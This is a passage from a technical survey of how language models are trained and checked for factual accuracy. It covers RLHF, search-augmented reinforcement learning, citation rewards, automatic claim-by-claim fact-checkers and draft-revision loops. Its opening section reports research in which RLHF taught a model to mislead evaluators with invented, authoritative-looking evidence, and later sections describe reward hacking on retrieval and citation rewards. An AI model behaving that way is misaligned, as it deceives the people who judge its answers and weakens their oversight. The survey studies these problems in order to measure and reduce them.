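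Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. They used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

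After RLHF with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, evaluators approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. They accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7% before RLHF. With a second reward model, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%, and their overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than chance. The model also invented evidence before RLHF, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. Afterwards the invented evidence included authoritative-looking statistics, and the model's arguments no longer switched sides halfway through.

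A later re-examination casts doubt on how far these numbers apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's training code had cut each story to 482 tokens, which they estimate made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model never saw the story at all. A model trained under these conditions can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

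Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but truncated the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains most of the failure to learn, but some of the original result depended on the older model or the prompt. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, or retrain with the second reward model or on the programming tasks that Wen and colleagues had also used.

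In a reply printed with another version of the post, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team defends the design. They write that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power, and that a reward model without the passage simulates a rater who has no time to read a long article. This fairly describes some real supervision, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention the cuts. Its figures are best read as measuring what happens when the judge can't consult the source. GopherCite's reward model was partly in that position, although the exact-quotation rule at least prevented outright invention. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the reward model the text around each quotation, and preferably some passages that the answering model did not choose.

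### Rewarding only the final answer

Many questions have short, known answers, and for these a program can give the reward. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters this way. The prompt tells the model to reason first and, if it lacks some knowledge, to write a search query between two markers. When the closing marker appears, the software pauses the model, runs the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, pastes in the top three passages and lets the model continue. The model can search again until it writes an answer or reaches the step limit.

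The model receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. It gets no examples of good searches and no separate reward for searching.

The finished text mixes the model's words with Wikipedia's, and this causes a problem for training. Reinforcement learning normally adjusts the probability of every token in an attempt. The model didn't write the retrieved passages, so making them more or less probable teaches it nothing about searching. Jin and colleagues therefore leave them out of the calculation. For each attempt, training increases

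(1 / Σₜ Iₜ) · Σₜ Iₜ · min(ρₜ · Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ),

where Iₜ is 1 if the model wrote token t and 0 if the search engine supplied it. The ratio ρₜ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Aₜ is the advantage, and the clipping removes any further gain from moving ρₜ more than ε away from 1. If an attempt contains 200 tokens of the model's own and 1,500 of retrieved text, then without the mask 88% of the terms in this average would concern Wikipedia's prose. In the experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% across seven question sets with the mask and 34.3% without it.

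The same model scored 30.4% with ordinary RAG and 27.6% when Jin and colleagues trained it to reason without a search engine. Some of the largest relative gains came on questions that need several facts. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, accuracy rose from 5.8% with ordinary RAG to 19.6%. The smaller model gained less, rising from 27.0% to 32.5% on average. During training the larger model began to search more often, because attempts with more searches tended to end in right answers. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also trained models to search without worked examples of reasoning.

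Jin and colleagues also found that the model learned faster with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, but that its reward collapsed after many steps. Training remained stable with their default, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which estimates the advantage using a second network that predicts the reward.

### Right answers that ignore the evidence

A reward based on the final answer is the same whether the model read the passages, already knew the answer or guessed it. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search model that ended its reasoning by saying it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then answered "Wilhelm Röntgen". The answer is correct and earns the full reward, but nothing in that last step of reasoning supports it. In another case, the search returned a page naming Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as a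 banker's parents, but Search-R1 wrote that there was no information about Louisa Goldman's husband.

Xu and colleagues measure three links in such a record: whether each search query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search takes account of the passages returned, and whether the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the second link. For the third, a program checks whether the words of the answer appear in the reasoning.

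Search-R1's queries nearly always followed from its reasoning, but it used the retrieved text much less consistently. On HotpotQA, where each question needs two or more facts, only 56.4% of its reasoning steps took account of that text. A variant with an extra reward for correct formatting would seem slightly better if judged only by accuracy, with 48.8% on Natural Questions against 48.0%. However, its score for using retrieved text was 24.1% against 68.5%, and its answer appeared in the preceding reasoning only 3.2% of the time, compared with 80.8%.

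To correct this, Xu and colleagues retrained Search-R1 with the reward

R = (answer is right) + 0.05 × (reasoning uses the retrieved text) + 0.02 × (reasoning contains the answer).

The small weights limit the reward a wrong answer can get for tidy reasoning, and accuracy fell when either weight exceeded 0.05. Claude was too slow and expensive to judge every attempt, so the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 of Claude's verdicts. The smaller model's verdicts matched one researcher's labels on 91 of 100 examples. They left out both extra rewards during the first pass through the training data, then phased them in. The table gives averages over the same seven question sets.

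| Training | Right answers | Reasoning uses retrieved text | Reasoning contains answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| With formatting reward | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| With reward for using retrieved text | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| With both new rewards | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

The improvement in the use of evidence is less certain than it looks, because the small model that measured it had also supplied the reward. The gain in accuracy doesn't have this problem, and three further training runs gave nearly the same accuracy (44.2% to 44.6%). Xu and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning makes answers more accurate, but their figures don't fit this well. The largest gain in accuracy, 4.2 points, was on the 2WikiMultiHopQA set, where the use of retrieved text rose by only half a point. On Natural Questions, the use of retrieved text rose by 17 points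 and accuracy by less than half a point.

Rewarding the use of evidence from the start raised that measure to 76.6%, with accuracy at 43.3%. Xu and colleagues call this reward hacking because the model concentrated on the easier reward and explored less. But the model was about as accurate as plain Search-R1, and they don't show that its higher score was undeserved. Someone who wants to trace a model's reasoning to its sources might prefer it.

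These measures also cover only what the model writes. In its reasoning, a model can mention a passage that did not influence its answer, and it can pass the third test just by stating the answer once before giving it. Menick and colleagues similarly cautioned that the passage GopherCite quotes need not be the reason for its answer. A stricter test would be to change a fact in the retrieved passage and check whether the answer changes with it.

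### Rewarding the citations

The simplest reward for a citation checks only that the cited work exists. In a Stanford course project, Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to cite medical papers from memory. A program looked up every reference in two scholarly indexes, CrossRef and OpenAlex, and computed

R = (valid − 2 × invalid) / N − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation),

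where N is the number of references. An answer with no references scores −1. After 750 training steps, the share of fabricated references on 40 test questions had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%. Further training made it slightly worse.

Goyal included the score of −1 so that the model couldn't avoid penalties by citing nothing, but this penalty is too small for a model this unreliable. If a share p of the references is real, the first term equals 3p − 2, which is above −1 only when p is more than a third. The trained model averaged −1.31, so it would have scored better without references. It kept citing about as many papers as before, presumably because it rarely or never produced an answer without references, so training had few or no such answers to reinforce.

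The reward also doesn't depend on what the cited papers say, so it improves reference grounding without directly training content grounding. Goyal saw the model shift towards citing famous journals and landmark trials, which are easier to remember. On one specialized question, it cited well-known papers on other subjects.

If a model can search, software can guarantee that the papers it cites exist more easily than training can. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters to find the paper that belongs at a given point in a scientific text, and accepts only papers that the model has retrieved from the Semantic Scholar index. The reward therefore only needs to measure whether the model chose the right paper. It is 1 if the model picks the paper that the text's author cited, and 0 otherwise. The search excludes the text itself, because its bibliography would reveal the answer.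 This reward comes closer to measuring relevance, but it relies on the author having cited a suitable paper, and it is 0 even for an equally good alternative.

Checking whether a source supports an answer requires a judge that reads the source. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a language model to score, from 0 to 1, whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. The model being trained could score well by citing everything it retrieved, so the judge also subtracts points for irrelevant citations. The coverage score has a weight of 3 and the final outcome reward has a weight of 2, so the model earns credit for finding the right documents even if it draws the wrong conclusion from them.

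*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) is stricter. It treats each step of a question as a checklist item, which the model completes by identifying the person or thing concerned and citing a source that supports the identification. The share of completed items adds to the reward only if the final answer is right. This prevents a model from being rewarded for well-cited wrong answers, but careful research that goes wrong at the last step gets no more reward than a wrong guess.

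Both designs still assign one score to a long series of actions. If a model makes 20 searches and the seventh finds the crucial page, the other 19 get the same credit. *STAMP* (2026) therefore identifies which search or page visit first retrieved the evidence that the judge later confirmed, and gives that step extra credit.

None of these judges checks whether the retrieved page is reliable, so a well-cited answer from an unreliable page can still get full marks. They also focus on the steps leading to one short answer, whereas a report of several paragraphs contains dozens of statements. Rewarding a report's accuracy requires a checker that can examine each statement.

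## Building an automatic fact-checker

Most long answers are partly right, so a single verdict is of little use. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Automatic checkers therefore split an answer into claims and judge each one separately.

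### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a model writes this invented paragraph:

> Nvidia is an inspiring company. Jensen Huang founded it in California in 1993 with two other engineers. Its first chip, the NV1, came out in 1997, and he sketched the design on a napkin.

First, a language model extracts the claims that evidence could confirm or refute. It leaves out the opening sentence, which is an opinion, and gets three claims from the rest.

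Second, each claim has to make sense on its own. "He sketched the design on a napkin" is useless as a search query, so the model replaces "he" with Jensen Huang and "the design" with the design of Nvidia's NV1 chip. If it gets a replacement wrong, the checker will test a claim that isn't in the answer.

Third, the checker searches for evidence, using either the claim itself or a model-written query. Fourth, a judging model reads the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. Under the usual rule, a claim is supported only if the evidence supports every part of it, and contradicted if the evidence contradicts any part. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

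| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang founded Nvidia in California in 1993 with two other engineers | A company history with the founders, place and year | Supported |
| Nvidia's first chip, the NV1, came out in 1997 | An article that dates the NV1 to 1995 | Contradicted |
| Jensen Huang sketched the design of the NV1 on a napkin | Pages about the NV1 with no mention of a napkin | Inconclusive |

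Finally, the checker combines the verdicts. The simplest way is to compute factual precision, the share of checked claims that the evidence supports. Here it is 1/3.

Search is often the weakest step. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on four collections of claims. Replacing the retrieved evidence with the evidence that annotators had marked as relevant made verdicts 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate. For climate claims from social media, language models did worse with keyword search results than with no evidence. The scores without evidence were inflated, however, because the wording of those claims often gave away the label.

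An automatic fact-checker needs to search for evidence. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge facts from its own biographies without any passages, it rated about 90% of them as supported, while human annotators had found support for 58%. When given passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT rated 65% as supported.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore made claim-by-claim checking a standard measurement. For an answer y and a knowledge source C, the score is

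f(y) = (atomic facts in y that C supports) / (all atomic facts in y),

where an atomic fact is a short sentence with one piece of information. A model's FActScore is the average over its answers, excluding those in which it declined to respond. The score measures only support from the chosen source. It assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions.

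Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people and found that 42.5% of InstructGPT's facts were supported, compared with 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from Perplexity, which could search the web. Min and colleagues then automated the check, and their best program estimated 58.7% for ChatGPT's biographies, almost the same as the human figure. Another program, which used ChatGPT as the judge, estimated 65.1% but was more accurate on individual facts. Its mistakes were mostly accepting unsupported facts, which raised its estimate, whereas the best program's mistakes cancelled out. A checker that ranks models well can therefore still be poor at finding the wrong sentence in an answer.

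In 2024 Wei, Yang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It searches Google instead of Wikipedia, so it can check answers on other subjects. It also adds steps to rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones. It then makes five searches per claim, using the earlier results to write each new query, before it reaches a verdict.

Factual precision alone rewards short answers, so SAFE came with a score that also measures how much an answer tells the reader. If an answer has T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

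precision P = S/T, recall R = min(S/K, 1), and F1@K = 2PR/(P + R),

where K is the number of supported claims expected of a full answer. With K = 20, an answer with two claims, both supported, has perfect precision but an F1 of only 0.18. An answer with 25 supported claims out of 40 gets 0.77.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE extracted trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number". It also split a remark about Longwood House, Napoleon's home on Saint Helena, into four overlapping claims, ranging from the claim that it is a place to the claim that it is one of the world's best Napoleonic museums. The remark therefore counted four times in the score. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after,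 so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. Annotators preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements.

To save searches, VeriScore uses each claim as a single query and reads up to ten results. Its claims tend to be longer than FActScore's, and some are hard to check this way. One example is the claim that winning a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker might find evidence of the victory and of the reputation, but not that the victory strengthened the reputation.

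*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure of factuality, with GPT-5 doing the extraction and judging.

### Why snippets mislead a checker

SAFE and VeriScore read snippets, the few lines that a search engine shows with each link, without opening the pages. This works for facts that encyclopedias state in one sentence, but evidence for a technical claim may be in a table or on page 40 of a PDF. An ambiguously worded snippet can also seem to confirm a false claim.

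Fan and colleagues, who built the HALLUHARD benchmark, give an example from particle physics. An answer cited a 2016 review for the claim that leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, can contribute to a rare decay. The snippets showed only that the review was about leptoquarks in general, so SAFE rejected the claim. HALLUHARD's judge opened the review and found the passage that supported it.

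That judge extracts claims with their citations. A planning model then writes a query, receives five sources and decides whether they are enough, repeating this up to five times. At each step it can open about two web pages and one PDF. Software cuts the text into blocks, and an embedding model selects the most relevant ones, up to roughly 1,500 words. The judging model then gives separate verdicts on whether the reference is real and whether it supports the claim. If it can't reach a verdict, the claim goes to another model that runs its own web searches.

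The test against two postgraduate students also included SAFE and an OpenAI model with web search. It used more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The first row of the table compares the students with each other, and the other rows compare each checker with the students' consensus.

| | Is the reference real and correctly described? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
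| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HALLUHARD's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

In about half of the cases where HALLUHARD's judge gave the right content verdict and SAFE gave the wrong one, SAFE was wrong because it lacked the relevant text. In the rest, the two checkers differed in how strictly they interpreted the claim. The students differed in the same way, with one accepting a source that paraphrased the claim and the other requiring the claim's own terms. The judge also sometimes rejected references over trivial errors, such as a citation that gave an article's last page as 644 instead of 645.

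The sample is too small to rank the checkers with confidence. The gap between SAFE and the new judge is about seven claims out of 120, and chance alone could move the judge's 87.9% by about six points either way. Claims from the same answer often share sources, so these 120 claims provide less information than 120 unrelated ones would. The subject matter also favours a checker that can open PDFs.

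Fan and colleagues ran a second check on 100 legal claims. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 94% of reference verdicts and 86% of content verdicts, which is close to the first result. However, the annotator was reviewing verdicts the judge had already given, which may have encouraged agreement.

Extraction worked well for the research questions. The extractor produced 128 claims, only one of which should have been left out. It missed none of the claims that the two students found, and it found three valid ones that both had overlooked.

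### Checkers of 2025 and 2026

Several recent checkers also read whole pages. The checker in *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, treats the pages that a report cites as key evidence, alongside pages it finds itself. *VeriFact* (2025) stores complete web pages with its test questions, so later users can check answers against the same evidence even if the live pages change. It also lists the facts that a good answer should include, so omissions can be measured more directly than with a fixed K.

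Reading full pages for every claim takes a lot of computation, and many designs use more thorough checks only for difficult claims. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) splits documents into chunks of 15 sentences and retrieves the best five for each claim. These first go to a small model trained to recognize when one text implies another. If the model is more than 99% confident that a chunk supports the claim, its verdict is final. Otherwise, a large model judges the claim. One of the checkers in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) labels a claim without searching if its confidence exceeds 0.995, and checks the other claims against full pages.

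Small dedicated models can often judge whether a document supports a claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents one with 770 million parameters that matched GPT-4's accuracy at a 400th of the cost. GPT-4 generated the model's training examples, which included realistic factual errors. The model has to be given the document, so another part of the system must find it.

Mistakes in the test data can change how fact-checking models rank. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and found that about 16% were mislabelled or ambiguous. In one ambiguous example, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. In others, the verdict depended on whether 1,000 is close enough to 1,000.3. After Seo and colleagues corrected or removed these examples, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second place to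 fifth among nine models. It was weakest on claims that required combining several facts. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 general-purpose models tested.

Other developers train one model to do several of the steps. *VeriFastScore* (2025) uses an 8-billion-parameter model that reads an answer and the collected evidence, then extracts and judges all the claims at once. It runs 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.94 for whole systems but only 0.80 for single answers, so it replaces VeriScore better when comparing models than when checking one answer.

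*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also trained a model to control the search. The model groups claims about the same person or event. If it is confident about every claim in a group, it judges them directly. Otherwise, it searches and writes a short summary of the evidence, which it can reuse for related claims. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the 1,447 training demonstrations after being given the correct verdicts. The table shows results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of human-annotated answers. Macro-F1 averages a checker's scores on supported and unsupported claims, so a checker can't do well by accepting everything.

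| | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer (8 billion parameters) | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2 |

The search counts are averages over this benchmark and another. The older methods probably look somewhat worse here than they are, because Zheng and colleagues scored only claims whose wording resembled an annotated claim, and methods that split sentences differently had fewer matches. Even so, the best checker in the table accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

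Confidence was also an imperfect guide to when a search was needed. On the second benchmark, EAVer's verdicts were right for 85.1% of its high-confidence claims, 67.3% of its medium-confidence claims and 80.4% of its low-confidence claims. EAVer skips the search for many high-confidence claims, so it has no chance to correct its errors on them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it does worst on medium-confidence claims because they concern familiar subjects and lead to vague queries. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 returns pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its award a year later.

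*ElementCheck* (2026) checks whole sentences instead of splitting them into claims. This preserves context and requires fewer verdicts, but a sentence that is half right still gets a single label.

### What a 12% error rate does

HALLUHARD's judge disagreed with the students' consensus on about 12% of content verdicts. Suppose that a checker makes 12% errors in both directions, accepting 12% of false claims and flagging 12% of true ones. An answer with 30 claims, 3 of them false, would on average give these results:

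| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 2.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| True claims | 3.24 | 23.76 | 27 |
| Total | 5.88 | 24.12 | 30 |

The checker flags about 5.9 of the 30 claims, and only 45% of those are false, while 98.5% of the claims it accepts are true. It reports an error rate of 19.6% when the true rate is 10%. True claims outnumber false ones nine to one, so a small error rate on true claims produces many false alarms. If half of the 30 claims were false, 88% of the same checker's flags would be right. As models become more accurate, a larger share of a checker's flags will be wrong unless the checker improves too.

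The average can be corrected if the checker's own error rates are known. Let e be the true share of false claims, a the share of false claims that the checker accepts, and b the share of true claims that it flags. The share it flags is then

f = e(1 − a) + (1 − e)b,

and solving for e gives

e = (f − b) / (1 − a − b).

With f = 0.196 and a = b = 0.12, this is 0.076/0.76 = 0.10, the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The correction doesn't show which of the flagged claims are false.

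The result depends heavily on b. If the checker flags 15% of true claims, the estimate drops to 6.3%, and if it flags 10%, the estimate rises to 12.3%. A test on 120 claims is too small to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 15%. The formula is also unsuitable for single answers, where chance alone could produce two flags or ten, and it gives a negative number whenever f is below b.

In practice, automatic fact-checkers seldom wrongly accept and wrongly reject claims at equal rates. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, audited VeriScore on 300 claims, half of which it had accepted. Two authors labelled the claims without seeing its verdicts. VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84%. Among the claims on which both annotators agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

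These percentages are shares of the checker's verdicts, while a and b are shares of false and true claims, so they don't fit into the formula above. But they allow a simpler correction. If the checker accepts a share A of the claims, the share that is really supported is

0.97 × A + 0.35 × (1 − A).

VeriScore measured a factual precision of 35% for biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The correction raises that to about 57%. This is a rough estimate, because the audit covered several models and two kinds of question, and the 97% and 65% figures exclude claims the annotators disagreed on. Developers can get a better estimate by having people label samples of both accepted and flagged claims from their own system.

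### Choices that change the score

The way a checker splits sentences can change the score even if every verdict is right. The claim about Nvidia's founding could become four, covering the founder, the place, the year and the two other engineers. The paragraph would then have four supported claims out of six, which would raise its factual precision from 33% to 67%. Extraction also varies from run to run. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half. Both annotators in their audit judged that 24 of the 300 extracted claims weren't claims.

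A fact-checker also needs a rule for irrelevant statements. FActScore counts them as unsupported, which matters most for Perplexity, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person it was writing about. Annotators labelled 64.9% of its output supported, 11.1% unsupported and 14.8% irrelevant, and the rest were refusals. Leaving out the irrelevant facts would raise its score from 71.5% to about 85%, and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%. VeriScore has the opposite problem, because it gives full credit to supported claims that don't address the question. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, a relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. But only about 55% of the claims it removed were actually irrelevant, so the true effect is probably smaller.

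The largest change comes from deciding what to do when the checker finds no evidence either way. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42.2% |

Factual precision is 55% if inconclusive claims count as unsupported, as they do in VeriScore, and 95% (176/185) if the checker ignores them. Neither figure is the share of claims that are true, because some inconclusive claims are made up and others are true but hard to document. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. Song and colleagues did a long search themselves and found no evidence for or against it.

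If the goal is to make every statement traceable, an unsupported claim should count as a failure even if it is true. Someone estimating how often a model is wrong should report all three verdicts, because the true error rate in this sample could be anywhere between 3% and 45%.

The choice of source affects how many claims lack evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the models' ranking changed. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web results had supported. A score therefore means little unless it is reported with the source and, if possible, the date of the search.

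Combining the verdicts into a score involves further choices, such as the value of K and how to count answers without claims. The Llama model's biographies had an F1 of 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29. Another choice mattered for one model in the study that had learned to give one-word answers, most of which contained nothing to check. Its factual precision on general questions was 10% if the researchers counted answers without claims as zero and 78% if they left them out.

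### Cost and time

Checking facts by hand takes time and money. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to check each biography, which had 26 to 41 facts. The two students in the HALLUHARD test needed around ten hours to check their ten answers, because they had to understand the cited papers first.

The cost of automatic checking depends mainly on the number of calls to models and search engines. SAFE can make up to 13 calls for one relevant claim: two to rewrite it and test its relevance, five to write queries, five to search and one to judge. An answer with 30 relevant claims could need 390 calls, plus those for extraction. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to run VeriScore on 400 GPT-4o answers with commercial models, or about $2.60 per answer. They then trained open models to do the same work, which removed the charges for model calls. On one graphics card, these models took about 36 seconds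 to extract the claims from each answer and about 0.7 seconds to judge each claim.

HALLUHARD's judge reads full documents but uses GPT-5-mini, a small and cheap model. Its searches cost about one cent per answer, and the rest of the cost came from model calls. In total, the judge cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model with web search and took a similar amount of time.

Much of the delay in older checkers comes from handling sentences and claims one at a time. The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to less than five seconds by sending the requests in parallel to a pool of models. This does not reduce the number of calls, whereas EAVer reduces the number of searches by grouping related claims.

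## Checking a draft before the user sees it

A system that uses a checker at answer time holds the draft back until it has acted on the verdicts:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The checker extracts the claims, looks for evidence and gives each claim a verdict or a score.
3. The system keeps supported claims and corrects those that the evidence contradicts. If the checker found nothing either way, the system can search again, remove the claim or mark it as uncertain.
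4. The model rewrites the text around each change.
5. The checker goes over the changed sentences and anything that depended on them. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until nothing changes or the system reaches a set number of rounds.
6. The user gets the answer with its sources. If the main claim didn't survive, the system declines to answer.

In the invented paragraph about Nvidia, the system would change the NV1's date from 1997 to 1995 and remove or mark the claim about the napkin. Removing a claim loses information that correcting it would keep. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore recommends that tests of revision report both how many claims gained support and how much of the draft's supported content remained.

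### Three early designs

Most later draft-checking loops borrow from three designs of 2022 and 2023. The scores for those three designs come from obsolete models, so they are useful mainly for comparing versions of the same design.

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) edits a finished passage to fit what a search finds. Google's PaLM model first writes questions covering everything in the passage. For each question, software runs a Google search, cuts five web pages into windows of four sentences and keeps the most relevant window. PaLM then states the answers that the passage and the evidence each imply, and edits the passage only if they differ. One example in the prompt concerns a claim that airflow switches between a sleeper's nostrils every 45 minutes. The search finds an article that gives about two hours, and the edit changes only the interval.

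The wording of a search affects which evidence it finds. When Gao and colleagues searched with a sentence claiming that California produces the most peaches, they found an article that repeated the claim. The question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article that named South Carolina.

In PaLM's answers to Natural Questions, annotators could fully attribute 35.4% of sentences to the evidence before RARR edited them and 43.4% afterward. RARR preserved the intent of 90% of the passages. An older editor reached 48.3% attribution but preserved the intent of only 16%, often because it cut the passage down to one sentence. RARR, by contrast, keeps claims it can't find a source for, including some that are made up. It also doesn't revise conclusions that depend on a fact it has corrected. In one passage, it changed the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from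 five to four but kept the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) has a model check its own draft without outside evidence. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that could expose errors in it, answers those questions and revises the draft. In the version that worked best on biographies, each question goes into its own prompt without the draft, because the model tends to repeat an error that is in its prompt. The model then compares each answer with the draft, using a separate prompt for each. With n questions, this takes about 2n + 3 model calls, many of which can run in parallel.

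Asking the same model again can help because narrow questions are often easier to answer. When Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right, but it correctly answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names. In the paper's example, a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, then correctly answers "Chicago" when asked where she was born.

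The FActScore of Llama's biographies rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages suggests that the average biography lost about half a supported fact (from 9.3 to 8.8) and nearly four unsupported ones (from 7.3 to 3.5). The lists lost a larger share of their correct content. One version removed about three-quarters of the wrong names but also a third of the right ones, and Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the loss of right names as relatively small.

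*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) lets the model search while it criticizes its draft. Prompted to identify what is wrong with the answer, the model writes a Google query, reads up to 400 characters from the top page, and can repeat this before writing a correction. The cycle of criticism and correction runs for at most three rounds and stops early if the answer stays the same twice in a row. The table shows how often ChatGPT's answers exactly matched a known answer, on 500 questions from each set.

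| | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, with reasoning | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| Criticism without search | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
| Criticism with search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |
| Criticism with search, applied only to wrong answers | 69.6% | 80.9% | 44.3% |

Searching accounts for most of the improvement on AmbigNQ and HotpotQA. The result in the last row requires an oracle to pick out the wrong answers, which no real system has, but it shows that the loop loses 7.6 percentage points on AmbigNQ by changing right answers to wrong ones.

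### Can a model correct itself without evidence?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers and try again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The test's wrong options look plausible, and the request for a review may have led the model to switch to another option.

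Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, accuracy rose on every test. The models could often produce a better answer but couldn't identify which answers needed revising. Another reported gain came from a first prompt that lacked some of the instructions. When Huang and colleagues added them, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

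Newer models can correct themselves on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several benchmarks, including SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values can be very hard to find, but are easy to check by putting them into the formula. The table compares these problems with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. All figures are shares of the whole question set.

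| | Right at first | Wrong changed to right | Right changed to wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 100% |
| HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
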